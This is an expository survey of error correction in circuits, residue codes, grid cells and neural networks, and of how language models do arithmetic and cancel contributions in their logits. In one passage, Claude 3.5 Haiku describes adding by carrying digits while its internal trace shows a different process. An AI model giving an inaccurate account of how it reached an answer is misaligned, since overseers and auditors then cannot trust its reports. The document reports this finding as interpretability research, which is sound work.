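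Suppose the three inputs should agree, and each is wrong with probability p, independently of the others. A perfect majority gate gives a wrong output if exactly two inputs are wrong, which has probability 3p²(1 − p), or if all three are, which has probability p³. The total is 3p² − 2p³. For p = 0.1 this is 0.027 + 0.001 = 0.028, so one vote removes almost three quarters of the errors.

Now let the gate itself flip its output with probability ε. The output is wrong if the majority is wrong and the gate works, or if the majority is right and the gate fails. Adding the two cases gives

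output error = ε + (1 − 2ε)(3p² − 2p³)

The initial inputs in the table are wrong 10% of the time. The last column shows the error rate that the outputs approach as more layers of such majority gates are added, if each gate's inputs are independent copies.

| Gate error ε | Error after one vote | Error after many layers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.028 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.037 | 0.010 |
| 0.08 | 0.104 | 0.107 |
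| 0.1 | 0.122 | 0.146 |
| 0.2 | 0.217 | 0.5 |

With a gate error of 0.1, the vote is wrong more often than these inputs are. Sun (2025), in *Noise Quantification and Control in Circuits via Strong Data-Processing Inequalities*, plots this case and finds that the gate helps only if its inputs are wrong between about 15% and 50% of the time. That range shrinks as the gate error ε grows, and it vanishes at ε = 1/6. At or above that gate error, the output is less reliable than the inputs for every input error rate p below one half, and repeated voting pushes the error rate toward one half.

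Hajek and Weller proved in 1991 that 1/6 is the exact noise limit for three-input gates of any type, not just majority gates, in circuits where each gate's output feeds only one other gate, as Evans and Schulman (2003) report in *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise of k-Input Gates*. Gates with more inputs tolerate more noise. For five inputs, Evans and Schulman's formula gives a limit of 7/30, or about 0.23.

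A working computer needs much better parts than this, because it has to compute as well as vote. The inputs to a computing gate can differ even when all are correct, so a single wrong input may spoil the output, and the error can rise to ε + 3p. Von Neumann alternated computing gates with voting gates and found that his construction controls errors only if ε is below 0.0073. It also triples the number of gates for every extra layer, or multiplies it by 59,049 for ten layers, and he called the procedure impractical.

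His alternative was to carry each signal on a bundle of many lines and to read the bundle as 1 if nearly all its lines are on, and as 0 if nearly all are off. The answer then no longer depends on any single gate. But computing with bundles can still increase the share of wrong lines. For example, suppose majority gates combine three bundles of five lines, line by line, where two bundles have four lines on and the third has none. The output bundle may have only three lines on, which doubles the share of wrong lines from one fifth to two fifths. Every computing step therefore needs a restoring step after it. Gacs (1989), in *Self correcting two dimensional arrays*, describes a restoring unit built from layers of majority gates, in which each gate takes three random lines from the layer before. If fewer than 30% of the incoming lines are wrong, fewer than 10% of the outgoing ones are, even though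 the unit's own parts fail 1% of the time. By the formula above, three layers are enough, since they reduce the share of wrong lines from 30% to about 22%, 13% and then 6%.

Von Neumann assumed that parts fail independently, as Hansen and Salamon later did for ensembles. He chose this assumption because it was the simplest, and wrote that dependent failures would be a good deal more realistic.

### Positions stored as remainders

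Repeating a symbol is a wasteful way to protect it. A residue code stores a number as its remainders after division by several fixed numbers. Let the positions be 0 to 11 and the divisors 3, 4, 5 and 7. Position 7 becomes (1, 3, 2, 0). Suppose that the third remainder changes from 2 to 4:

| Divisor | Remainder read | Positions that fit |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1, 4, 7, 10 |
| 4 | 3 | 3, 7, 11 |
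| 5 | 4 (should be 2) | 4, 9 |
| 7 | 0 | 0, 7 |

Position 7 fits three of the four remainders. Position 4 fits two, and no other position fits more than one, so the decoder returns 7.

This works for any single error. Two different positions that share two remainders must differ by a multiple of both divisors, which is at least 3 × 4 = 12, and no two positions between 0 and 11 are that far apart. Any two positions therefore share at most one remainder and differ in at least three. The remainders by 3 and 4 are enough to identify all 12 positions, and the other two only protect against errors. The four remainders can form 3 × 4 × 5 × 7 = 420 patterns, of which the code uses 12. Using all 420 to label 420 positions would give a much longer range but no protection, because every wrong pattern would be the correct pattern for some other position.

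Two errors can make the decoder pick the wrong position. If the second remainder also changes, from 3 to 0, the pattern becomes (1, 0, 4, 0), which matches position 4 in three remainders and position 7 in only two. If all four remainders are wrong, they may form (2, 0, 3, 1), the legal pattern for 8, and the decoder cannot detect the error.

The comparison with modular addition is therefore limited. Like a neuron that supports a block of numbers, a single remainder doesn't identify one number, but it is exactly right until a fault occurs, and the decoder relies on most remainders staying right. In the network of He and colleagues, nearly all the neurons favor a wrong number on any given input, though none of them is faulty. A decoder that looks for the closest legal pattern could not recover from that share of wrong symbols. A code needs its errors to be few, or at least small, but they don't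 have to balance as they do in that network.

### Grid cells

Some brain cells seem to store position in a similar way. Grid cells, in a part of the mammalian brain called the entorhinal cortex, fire when the animal is at any of many evenly spaced places. *The Contribution of Spatially Tuned Brain Cells to Human Navigation Performance* explains that, because of this repetition, one cell can't identify the animal's location. The cells form modules, and those in a module share the same spacing. Each module gives the animal's position within a repeating cycle, much like a remainder, and modules with different spacings together identify one place. The review *From A to Z* compares grid cells to a residue number system, whose capacity is greatest, under certain assumptions, when the spacings have no common factor.

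Sreenivasan and Fiete (2011), in the Supporting Information to their paper on the grid code, argue that the repetition gives grid cells an unusual resistance to noise. They illustrate this with two images, treating the brightness of each pixel, from 0 to 255, as a location. One code uses 18 modules of 50 cells each, with cycles between 10 and 78 brightness levels long. The other is a conventional population code, also with 900 cells, each of which prefers a single level. They added noise to the stored picture, decoded it, and repeated this 20 times. The conventional code left the pictures badly degraded, while the grid code kept them close to the originals. By the noise levels they give, the conventional code adds an error of about 6 levels in each round, and these errors accumulate because nothing corrects them between rounds.

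Every module in this simulation is always wrong by about a tenth of its cycle. The code tolerates these errors because the modules together could label far more than 256 levels, so most combinations of readings correspond to no level. Small errors in all the modules leave the combination closer to the true level than to any distant one. Sreenivasan and Fiete point out that repetition alone wouldn't achieve this, since modules that all had the same spacing couldn't distinguish one cycle from the next. They also note that the code gives up some local precision in exchange for protection against large mistakes.

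*Size Matters* describes recordings by Hardcastle and colleagues in which the error in rodents' grid cells grew as the animals crossed open ground and shrank at the walls. The code could work properly and still not prevent this. If an animal overestimates its speed, all modules shift by the same distance and together form the valid pattern for a place a little further on, so only outside information, such as a wall, can reveal the mistake.

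It is also unclear whether brains use such codes to compute as well as to remember. *Fault-Tolerant Neural Networks from Biological Error Correction Codes* (2022) proves that a network built on grid codes can compute as reliably as desired if the noise in its neurons stays below a threshold. Mammals have only about ten grid-cell modules, and a naive estimate for that number gives a threshold that is low compared with biological noise. That estimate is a lower bound, though, and constructions that tolerate more noise may exist.

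In a Hopfield network, neurons drive one another until their activity settles into a stored pattern, so the network repairs a damaged pattern without a separate decoder. Fiete, Schwab and Tran (2014), in *A binary Hopfield network with 1/log(n) information rate*, describe such networks as codes that are their own decoders and apply one to grid cells.

### Neurons that take over at once

In the model in *Optimal compensation for neuron loss* (Barrett, Denève and Machens, 2016), the network's own activity also corrects errors, but it keeps a sum constant instead of restoring a legal pattern. For example, two neurons might represent the number 300 by the sum of their firing rates, with each firing 150 times a second. If one dies, the other must double its rate to keep the sum at 300. In the model it does so immediately, without any change in the strength of its connections.

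In a two-neuron network, each neuron receives the signal as excitation and the other neuron's output as inhibition, so its voltage tracks the gap between the signal and the neurons' combined output. It fires only if a spike would narrow that gap. When one neuron dies, its inhibition stops, the gap reopens sooner, and the survivor fires twice as often. In larger networks, the same mechanism keeps excitation and inhibition closely balanced. A network of 80 excitatory and 20 inhibitory neurons kept its signal intact after losing 75% of each type.

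No neuron in this model has a correct firing rate independent of the others. Rates of 100 and 200 would represent 300 as well as 150 and 150 do, and the network settles on the even split only because it also penalizes high firing rates. In another two-neuron example, one neuron's rate falls to zero as the signal rises. The other neuron's rate then climbs more steeply, because the first neuron's rate can fall no further. Someone who recorded only the second neuron would see the bend in its response curve and could easily look for the cause in that neuron.

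Compensation fails when no remaining neuron can push the output in the direction needed. Barrett and colleagues tested a network of 32 neurons that represented two signals. Losing a quarter of them did no harm. When they removed half, no neuron with a negative weight on the first signal was left. Because firing rates can't drop below zero, the network could no longer represent negative values of that signal. The second signal was largely unaffected. With random losses, the same network tolerated the removal of 70–80% of its neurons, or 40–50% if no neuron could fire more than 80 times a second. A network of four neurons, each covering its own quarter of the range, couldn't tolerate the loss of any of them.

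The evidence from real brains is indirect. Barrett and colleagues found that their model can explain how neurons' responses changed after silencing experiments in several animals, but there was little data on what happens just after neurons are lost, and they left a strict test to future work. Language models also compensate for missing parts, although nobody designs them to do so.

### Computing with overlapping features

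Artificial networks face a version of the noise problem even when every part works perfectly. In superposition, reading one feature picks up some interference from the others. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) discusses the smallest case, two features in a single dimension. Suppose one feature pushes the stored number up and the other pushes it down. If only one is present, the sign shows which, and a ReLU for each direction reads both features correctly. If both are present at equal strength, they cancel and both readings are zero. Sparsity, meaning that few features are present at once, therefore plays the same role as the restriction to legal patterns in a code. The nonlinearity also matters, because any purely linear readout leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained.

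Storing features is easier than computing with them. In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) studied how a network can work out, for every pair of features, whether both are present. The obvious solution uses one neuron per pair to compute ReLU(a + b − 1), which is 1 only if a and b are both 1. In their construction, each neuron sums a random selection of features and subtracts 1, so it fires if any two features in its selection are present. The readout for a pair averages all the neurons whose selections include both features.

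Suppose 100 neurons include both A and B, and five of these also include C. If A and B are present, all 100 neurons output 1 and the average is 1. If A and C are present, the five wrongly output 1 and the average is 0.05. If all three are present, the five output 2 and the average is 1.05. A cut-off at 0.5 gives the right answer each time.

The neurons never output a negative number, so their errors all have the same sign and cannot cancel in this readout. The average stays accurate only because the 95 neurons without an error dilute the five that have one. This stops working when too many features are present. If A appears with ten other features but without B, and each of the ten is in five of the neurons, the average reaches 0.5 and the readout becomes ambiguous.

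Hänni and colleagues prove that random selections keep every readout within a chosen distance ε of the correct 0 or 1, for every input with few enough features. The number of neurons grows as the eighth power of the logarithm of the number of features, divided by ε². For a million features, Shi and colleagues calculate that the logarithmic factor is about 25 billion. With ε = 0.1, the bound is 2.5 trillion neurons, ignoring constants, whereas using one neuron per pair would take half a trillion. The result is therefore useful for understanding what is possible as the number of features grows without limit, but we can learn very little from it about networks of realistic size.

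Random weights also make the pairs readable, and here errors do cancel. The readout adds the neurons to which both features contribute with the same sign and subtracts those to which they contribute with opposite signs. If either feature is missing, the two groups balance on average, and the remaining error shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of neurons. Researchers often train a probe, a simple readout, to test whether a network represents a concept. Hänni and colleagues warn that a probe can succeed on a combination of features that the network never uses, because even a random layer would make it readable.

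The small errors accumulate in a deep network, and Hänni and colleagues handle them much as von Neumann did. After each computing layer they insert an error-correction layer, which reduces interference of up to ε in the features to a much lower level. It does this by rounding. For instance, ReLU(2x − 0.5) − ReLU(2x − 1.5) turns every reading below 0.25 into exactly 0 and every reading above 0.75 into exactly 1. That version would need two neurons per feature, while superposition is meant to represent more features than there are neurons, so their layer does the rounding with overlapping neurons. Alternating the two kinds of layer lets a narrow network imitate a much wider logical circuit of almost any depth, on all but a negligible fraction of inputs.

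*On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) describes a method that restores every output to exactly 0 or 1, so no error passes to the next layer. The method allows at most two inputs to be active at a time. Ignoring constants, it needs a width of about √m · log m to compute m outputs, which is about 20,000 neurons for a million outputs. Storing the same outputs without computing them takes a width that grows only with log m.

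### What trained networks do

These constructions show that suitable weights exist, but training might never find them. Shi and colleagues recount a dispute over a small trained network. In 2025, Braun and colleagues trained a network with 50 neurons to apply ReLU separately to each of 100 features. It did better than a network that handles 50 features perfectly and ignores the rest, which suggested that it computed more functions than it had neurons. Bhagat and colleagues showed in 2026 that the set-up had mixed the features slightly into one another's target values. When they removed the mixing, the advantage disappeared.

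Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim then trained networks on the clean task in 2026. With the usual squared error, the network again handled half the features and ignored the others. With the fourth power of the error, it handled them all. Under the fourth power, one error of size 1 adds as much to the loss as sixteen errors of size 0.5, compared with four under squared error, so training more strongly favors spreading the error out. In the resulting network, each feature uses five to seven of the 50 neurons, and each neuron handles ten to twelve features. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim moved one feature's activation pattern onto the neurons of another, the strongest output moved to that other feature in every pair they tried.

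The network had thus learned a code with overlapping neurons, broadly similar to the one that Hänni and colleagues designed, but it had not learned to correct errors. Its outputs rose only about 0.81 times as steeply as they should have, and because it had a single layer, no later layer could restore them.

The evidence for active error correction in language models comes from activation plateaus, regions where small changes to a network's activations barely alter its output. A network that corrects small disturbances should have such plateaus, and larger changes should suddenly affect its output. Heimersheim and Mendel reported in 2023 that activations in GPT-2 small sit on plateaus. Hänni and colleagues call this weak evidence for error correction.

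A flat response alone doesn't show that a network repairs its activations, because other mechanisms could also flatten it. A neuron whose total is far below zero hardly reacts to a small change, and softmax probabilities barely move when one logit is far ahead, but neither effect cleans up a feature. Researchers can run a stronger test inside the network. If it corrects errors, the activations themselves should return towards their original values over the next layers after a small nudge. If the nudge mimics the interference a feature receives from other features, it should fade when it is below a certain size, and above that size the network should treat the feature as fully present.

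## Arithmetic in language models: many rough rules added together

A language model can learn arithmetic just by learning to predict text, and many models answer 226 − 68 correctly without writing out any steps. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) traced such answers to individual neurons in Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. They conclude that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a general procedure or memorised answers. This is a large collection of rough rules, such as "the result is between 150 and 180", each of which slightly favours a set of possible answers.

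The prompts were bare problems such as "226 − 68 =", using the four basic operations and whole numbers up to 300. All four models treat each number in this range as a single token, so each possible answer has its own logit, as in modular addition.

### From the whole model to 200 neurons per layer

To find which parts of a model matter for arithmetic, Nikankin and colleagues replaced the output of one attention head or MLP layer at a time with its output on an unrelated problem, such as 21 + 17. They measured how much probability the original problem's answer lost and the unrelated problem's answer gained. In Llama3-8B, six heads were enough for addition, subtraction or division, while multiplication needed twenty. Three heads are used in all four operations. Each copies one part of the problem (the first number, the operator or the second number) to the final token, where the MLP layers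 compute the answer.

This circuit had an average faithfulness of 0.96, a score that compares the right answer's logit with the largest logit. The score can be close to 1 even when a wrong answer has a slightly higher logit, so 0.96 doesn't mean that the circuit answered 96% of problems correctly.

Nikankin and colleagues ran the same replacement test on single neurons and found that few of them matter. Faithfulness stayed high when they kept only the 200 most important neurons in each later layer, roughly 1.5% of the total, and set the others to their averages. About 45% of the neurons important for each operation were unique to that operation.

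They then tried to match each of these neurons, 3,200 per operation, with a rule. Most rules require the result, or one of the two numbers, to lie in a certain range, leave a certain remainder or have certain digits in certain places. To test a neuron against a rule that fits, say, 1,000 problems, they took the 1,000 problems on which the neuron was most active and counted how many fit the rule. For rules about the result, they instead took the problems where the neuron most helped the right answer. A neuron matched a rule if at least 60% of these problems fit it, and 91% of the neurons matched at least one rule.

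That threshold is strict for narrow rules and lenient for broad ones. "The first number is even" is true of half of all problems, so a neuron unrelated to evenness would score about 50%.

### How rough rules single out 158

One neuron in layer 24 activates when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of numbers in that range. The table combines this rule with two others of the kinds that Nikankin and colleagues found. For simplicity, each rule adds 1 to the score of every number that fits it.

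| Rule | 158 | 168 | 155 | 188 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result is between 150 and 180 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Result ends in 8 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Result leaves remainder 2 when divided by 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Sum | **3** | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Of the numbers below 1,000, 31 fit the first rule, 100 fit the second and 333 fit the third, but the only number that fits all three is 158. The rules work as a vote, so their errors don't have to cancel for the right answer to win. But with so few rules, the right answer can easily lose its lead. Without the first rule, 158 would tie with 33 other numbers, such as 8, 38 and 188.

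In this idealised version every rule is true but incomplete, whereas real neurons also add errors. As in modular addition, a neuron promotes the same numbers in the same order whenever it is active. One subtraction neuron in layer 29 matches the rule "the result is divisible by 8", but the ten numbers it promotes most, headed by 192, 384 and 288, are all multiples of 16. On 20 − 12, it would favour 192 over 8. Its top answer is wrong on almost every problem. The rule is correct, but the neuron's ranking of the numbers that fit it adds an error that other neurons have to outweigh.

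Neurons that respond to only one of the two numbers often don't promote plausible answers. Nikankin and colleagues suggest that these neurons write information for later layers to use. If so, direct logit attribution would give a misleading measure of their contribution.

### Removing a rule

If the rules produce the answers, removing one should mainly lower accuracy on the problems it fits. For each rule, Nikankin and colleagues set all the neurons that matched it to zero, then tested 100 problems that fitted the rule and 100 that did not. Accuracy on the fitting problems fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, and it fell less on the others. The second group serves as a control because setting neurons to zero can do general damage, which should affect both groups.

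Removing one rule left most answers correct, because some neurons don't respond to problems that fit their rule and the other rules still support the right answer. Nikankin and colleagues therefore also removed neurons from several of the rules that fit a given problem. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 such neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every stage of training they checked. Removing randomly chosen rule neurons reduced accuracy much less.

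Llama3-8B got 97% of additions and 96% of subtractions right, while Pythia-6.9B got 30% and 4%. To find out why some problems go wrong, Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 that Llama3-8B had solved with 50 that it had not. On average, more neurons matched the failed problems, so these problems did not lack rules, but their neurons gave the right answer slightly less total support.

That comparison leaves out how much the neurons contributed to the wrong answer the model gave, which matters just as much. The model can still get a problem wrong when it fits many rules, if several of those rules also boost the same wrong number.

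### A rough size and a last digit

In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic used a different method and found a similar division of labour in Claude 3.5 Haiku. As Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues describe in *Circuit Tracing*, they train a more interpretable component to imitate the model's MLP layers, then follow the computation through a "replacement model" that uses this component in place of those layers. The units in the trace are the component's features, not the model's own neurons.

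For 36 + 59, the trace contains two main paths. One estimates the sum's rough size, with features for "near 36" and "near 60" leading to a feature for sums near 92. The other finds the last digit, with a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9 leading to a feature for sums ending in 5. Neither path gives the answer by itself. But numbers ending in 5 are 10 apart, so an estimate less than 5 off is enough to pick the right one. Here the estimate of 92 is 3 off, and the nearest number ending in 5 is the correct sum, 95.

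The feature for 6 + 9 also activates in text that contains no written sum. In one citation, the model had to predict the year volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* came out, which means adding 36 to 1959. When the researchers replaced the 6 + 9 feature with the one for 9 + 9, the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998.

When the researchers asked Claude how it had added 36 and 59, it replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and then added the tens, but the trace for that conversation showed the same two paths as before. They think the model learned to describe addition by imitating explanations in its training data, and learned to add by a separate process. An auditor therefore can't rely on the model's description of how it computed an answer.

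Language models also seem to use rough size to decide what to carry in longer sums. Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, had Qwen3-4B add three ten-digit numbers. In a shorter sum, 123 + 392 + 136, the hundreds digit depends on the carry from the tens and units. The tens add up to 14 and the units to 11, which together make 151, or 1.51 hundreds, so the carry is 1. Wen and colleagues found that the model's activations vary smoothly with this total before it is rounded. They propose that the model estimates the total with some noise and then rounds down. If the true value is 1.98, a small overestimate takes it past 2 and makes the digit one too high.

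This explains why many of the model's mistakes are off by exactly one. In this account, the errors come from a single noisy estimate rather than too little support from many rules. Simple readouts could often recover the correct digit from the activations even when the model answered wrong. Both explanations may hold, because Nikankin and colleagues studied much smaller numbers that the model writes in one step.

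### The same problem in symbols, words and code

The format of a problem can change how often a model solves it. Llama-3-8B got 75% of multiplications right in plain symbols, 97% as Python code and 65% as word problems. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) asked whether each format uses its own neurons. In each of three Llama models, they ranked the neurons separately for each format and looked at those that ranked highly in all three formats.

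The overlap was greatest among the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer, and lower-ranked neurons were more specific to one format. For addition and subtraction, keeping only 100 to 500 shared neurons in each of the later MLP layers preserved almost all of the faithfulness. Multiplication and division needed more neurons.

Naganna and colleagues then took problems that the model solved in one format but not in another, and copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. Copying about 50 neurons per layer corrected more than 97% of failed additions and subtractions. The method also corrected 80–85% of failed multiplications. Copying random neurons instead corrected almost nothing.

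They conclude that failures in one format mostly come from wrong activations in shared neurons, not from a separate set of neurons. The experiment supports this but doesn't show where the wrong activations come from. Activations copied from a successful run already carry the right answer, so they would also repair a failure that began earlier, for example if the attention heads had picked the wrong number out of a sentence.

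Although the shared neurons were important, on average only 30.6% of them matched the same kinds of rule in all three formats, from 20.1% for multiplication to 53.9% for addition. Most of the others matched sets of rules that partly overlapped across formats. An auditor who labelled the neurons using symbols alone would therefore find the right neurons for code, but would often describe their role there incompletely or inaccurately.

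In *Beyond the Readout*, Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026) studied Gemma4-12B, which can read a sum as text or from a picture. They searched near the end of the network for 22 directions in the residual stream that carry the answer, meaning that swapping the values along them between two problems swaps the answers. Directions from one medium recovered only 53.2% of the effect in the other when the operation stayed the same. After a single rotation and rescaling, they recovered 91.4%. The model arranges numbers in the same way for both media, but along different directions.

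### Waves behind the rules

Other researchers describe the same skill in terms of the waves that small networks use for modular addition. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) found in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* that three mid-sized models represent a number as a point on a generalised helix. One direction tracks the number's size, and several circles track its position in repeating cycles, as a clock hand does. In the model they analysed most closely, MLP layers 14 to 18 combine the two numbers' helices into one for their sum, and layers 19 to 27 use that helix to raise the logits for the correct answer.

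Kantamneni and Tegmark take a helix for the sum as strong evidence that the models use the clock algorithm. The work on small networks suggests more caution, since a pizza network also produces waves that peak at the sum. A helix for the sum shows that the model has computed the answer, but not which algorithm it used.

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) identified 28 neurons that do this work in layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B, about 0.2% of that layer's neurons. Their activity rises and falls regularly as the sum increases. The neurons form groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and each group writes to the circle with its own period. Setting all 28 to zero reduced accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%. Removing all the layer's other neurons instead reduced it only to 86%.

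A single neuron can only push back and forth along one fixed line on its circle, but the pushes of a group add up to an arrow that points to the right place. For 18 + 4, the group with period 10 points to 2, and the group with period 2 points to "even". When Feucht and colleagues removed just the two neurons with period 2, probability shifted from the right answer to neighbouring numbers of the wrong parity.

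The model also uses these neurons when addition is one step in a larger problem. To find which month is six months after August, it first computes 6 + 8 = 14 and later converts 14 to February.

Waves and rules can describe the same neuron. A wave with period 10 would match a rule about the last digit, one with period 5 a rule about remainders, and one with a long period a rule about ranges. Much of the bag of heuristics could therefore be a wave-based calculation described one neuron at a time. Probably not all of it is, because the neuron for multiples of 8 fits none of the six periods. Nikankin and colleagues regard waves as one part of a larger mechanism.

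### Does "no algorithm" follow?

Nikankin and colleagues use "algorithm" to mean a robust general procedure, such as the column addition that children learn. Their results are good evidence that these models don't use column addition, but much weaker evidence against other procedures. This is because single neurons can look like rules of thumb even when the network follows an exact formula, as in the modular addition network of He and colleagues.

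Mistakes don't settle the matter either, since a pizza network with only one circle also makes many, and its formula explains which ones.

It is useful to ask whether the neurons are coordinated. If the rules are independent, knowing some of them should be little help in predicting the rest. If they are parts of a wave-based calculation, the neurons in each group should cover the circle so that their errors cancel, and one could calculate from a neuron's direction how removing it will shift the answers. Feucht and colleagues found evidence of this coordination, but only for 28 neurons in one layer.

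The wave account fits Gemma4-12B, a newer model, less well than it fits Llama-3.1-8B. Juan and colleagues used only the 11 directions that best matched waves and recovered 84% of the effect of exchanging answers in Llama, but 23% in Gemma. This may be partly because Gemma produces numbers one digit at a time, so it has to keep the rest of the answer for later.

Juan and colleagues found that 13 of the 22 directions in Gemma have no direct effect on which digit the model writes next, but carry the rest of the answer. They set these 13 directions to their values for 57 and the other nine to their values for 52. The model still wrote 5 first, but in 77.6% of cases its top choice for the following digit was 7 instead of 2. Direct logit attribution at the first digit would give these 13 directions no credit.

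## Components that push against the model's own prediction

Many units in a language model lower the logit of the token that the model goes on to predict, unlike an arithmetic neuron that favours the wrong number but still raises the logit of the right one. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, measured this opposition in 18 models, six trained for the study and twelve released by other developers. Each unit is either a neuron or a channel of an attention head, which is one of the numbers in the vector that the head moves between tokens. Most of the detailed results come from a baseline model with 46,080 units and the same design as GPT-2 Small.

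The opposing contributions came to a median of seven times the net, which is support minus opposition. If the net is 1 logit, the opposition is 7 and the support is 8. In the baseline model the ratio is 20, so a net of 1 logit is left from about 21 logits of support and 20 of opposition. Oskin's main text divides by the net, but the abstract compares the opposition with the mass "carrying" the token. That sounds like the total support, which can't be right because opposition seven times as large as the support would give the token a negative sum.

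Oskin measures each contribution relative to the average token in the vocabulary. A unit therefore "opposes" the predicted token if it raises that token's score less than the average token's, but it may still increase the predicted token's lead over the runner-up. For example, a unit that subtracts 1 from the predicted token's score and 3 from the runner-up's widens the lead by 2.

### Counting by size or by net

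Suppose seven units contribute +6, +4, +3, +1, −2, −3 and −4 to a logit. Their absolute values add up to 23, and it takes the six largest to reach 90% of that total (20.7). Their signed values add up to 5, and the +6 unit alone exceeds 90% of that total (4.5).

Across 115 predictions that the baseline model made with a probability of at least 0.3, the median prediction takes 23,971 units by absolute size and 53 by net. In the twelve released models, the count ranged from 3,291 to 210,394 by absolute size and from 31 to 330 by net. OPT had the lowest counts and is the only one of the twelve that uses ReLU. A version of the baseline that Oskin trained with ReLU also had much less cancellation than the others.

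The larger count shows how many units move the logit up or down. Oskin calls it wrong, and it is wrong as a count of the units that support the answer. The count by net is the smallest number of units whose contributions could add up to 90% of the surplus.

That number is small partly because of the order in which the units are added. With the largest positive contributions first, the running total in the example goes 6, 10, 13, 14, 12, 9, 5. It passes 4.5 at the first unit and peaks at nearly three times the net of 5. Stopping at the first unit treats the other six as cancelling one another, which they nearly do, since they add up to −1. It is equally valid arithmetically to cancel the +6 against the −4 and the −2, and the +3 against the −3, which leaves the +4 and the +1 to account for the total.

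In the baseline model, the support is about 21 times the net, and the 53 units supply only around 4% of that support. Oskin found that raising the threshold from 90% to 99% of the net increases the number of units by at most a quarter. The threshold therefore hardly matters, but this comparison doesn't show whether the order of the units matters, because the running total reaches both thresholds early in its climb.

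The count by net can also fall because opposing contributions have grown. If 100 units contribute +1 each and 50 contribute −1 each, the net is 50 and it takes 45 supporting units to reach 90% of it. With 90 opposing units, the net is 10 and it takes nine, although the support is the same. Something similar happened in one of Oskin's training runs, where four attention channels wrote nearly the same large values at every position. The count by net dropped to one or two, and returned to 94 when Oskin subtracted each unit's average contribution. *Every Component Is a Lookup* passes credit back through several layers, and Oskin notes that dividing by the net there made the ranking of units no better than chance.

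### Removing the units, or keeping only them

The count by net therefore needs support from experiments that change the model. In the first, Oskin removed the largest positive contributors, one more each time, at the position where the model makes its prediction. Among the 73% of predictions that changed, the median number of removals needed was 13. The other 27% stayed the same even after Oskin removed all the units that carried 90% of the net.

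Removing the same number of random units changed at most 5% of predictions. This is a weak control, because 13 units drawn at random from 46,080 include one of the 53 only about 1.5% of the time. Comparing different rankings is more informative. Oskin divided the fall in the predicted token's logit by the average change in all other logits, so that general damage would not count as success. When Oskin removed 16 units, this ratio was 5.1 for units ranked by signed contribution, 2.9 by absolute contribution and 3.0 by activation. The units selected by signed contribution therefore matter especially to the predicted token. Its logit fell by only about half the sum of the removed contributions, because the remaining units partly compensated.

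The second experiment looked for a small set of units that gives the same prediction when all other units at that position are set to zero. The search starts with the units whose removal changed the answer. If those units don't reproduce the answer, the search adds the units that feed them. Once the set reproduces the answer, the search discards every unit the set doesn't need. Oskin excluded the 12% of the 150 predictions that needed no units at all because the current token's own vector already led to the right answer. The search succeeded on 115 of the rest, with a median of eight units.

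Eight random units gave the right token on none of the 115 predictions, and the eight largest contributors gave it on 7%. The random control is again weak, because it draws only one set while the search tries many and checks each against the known answer. A stricter control would run the same search for a wrong token. On a fifth of predictions, searches from different starting points found sets with no unit in common, so more than one set of units can work.

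Setting all the other units to zero also removes those that oppose the prediction, which makes the test easier to pass. When Oskin kept only the units picked out by their contributions, the prediction stayed the same in 33% of cases with the rest set to zero, 5% with averages and 3% with values from other inputs. As a better check on the sets found by search, Oskin replaced the missing units with a fixed linear map that predicts each layer's output from its input. A related search then needed a median of 18 units, compared with 16 when the missing units were set to zero. So small sets can produce the right token even when the other units aren't set to zero, although they may still work differently from the full model.

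### Is the opposition only background?

According to Oskin, most of the opposing mass is unrelated to the prediction. It comes from units that move information between layers and keep the residual stream organised, and their outputs happen to point slightly towards or away from any given token. These small effects can add up to large totals. If each of 46,080 units added or subtracted 0.01 logits at random, the opposition would total about 230 logits and the net would typically be about 2.

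Oskin tested whether models have units that rule out plausible wrong answers, using pairs of positions where the last four tokens were the same but the model confidently predicted different tokens. The token predicted at one position was a plausible wrong answer at the other. If such units exist, they should push that token down more than they push down other tokens. Oskin compared it with another of the model's top fifty candidates and with a random token, and also removed the eight units that pushed each token down hardest.

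| Model | Opposition ÷ support, losing token | Same, other candidate | Same, random token | Logit rise after removing eight, losing token | Same, other candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.96 | 0.97 | 1.02 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| GPT-2 Small | 0.86 | 0.88 | 1.01 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| Gemma-3 1B | 0.86 | 0.87 | 1.00 | 2.3 | 2.2 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.91 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 1.3 | 1.4 |

Opposition to the loser is no greater than opposition to a token that was never close to winning. Oskin also randomly shuffled the signs of the loser's contributions while keeping their sizes. In the baseline model, 26% of all units accounted for 90% of the opposing mass both before and after shuffling, so the real opposition is no more concentrated than expected by chance. The other models differed by at most about one percentage point.

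These controls cover losing tokens, but the figure of seven times is for the winning token. In the baseline model, the winning token's ratio is 20 to 21, or 0.95, close to the losing token's 0.96. The comparison is rough because the predictions differ, but it suggests that the opposition to the winning token is ordinary too.

The results are good evidence that most of the opposing mass is not directed at particular tokens, but they don't show that the model doesn't need the units that produce it. When Oskin kept only a circuit of 57 units at one position, the predicted token's lead over the next-highest token fell by 10.8 logits. Keeping a random set of the same size lowered it by 36.2. Some of the units left out of the circuit supply inputs it depends on.

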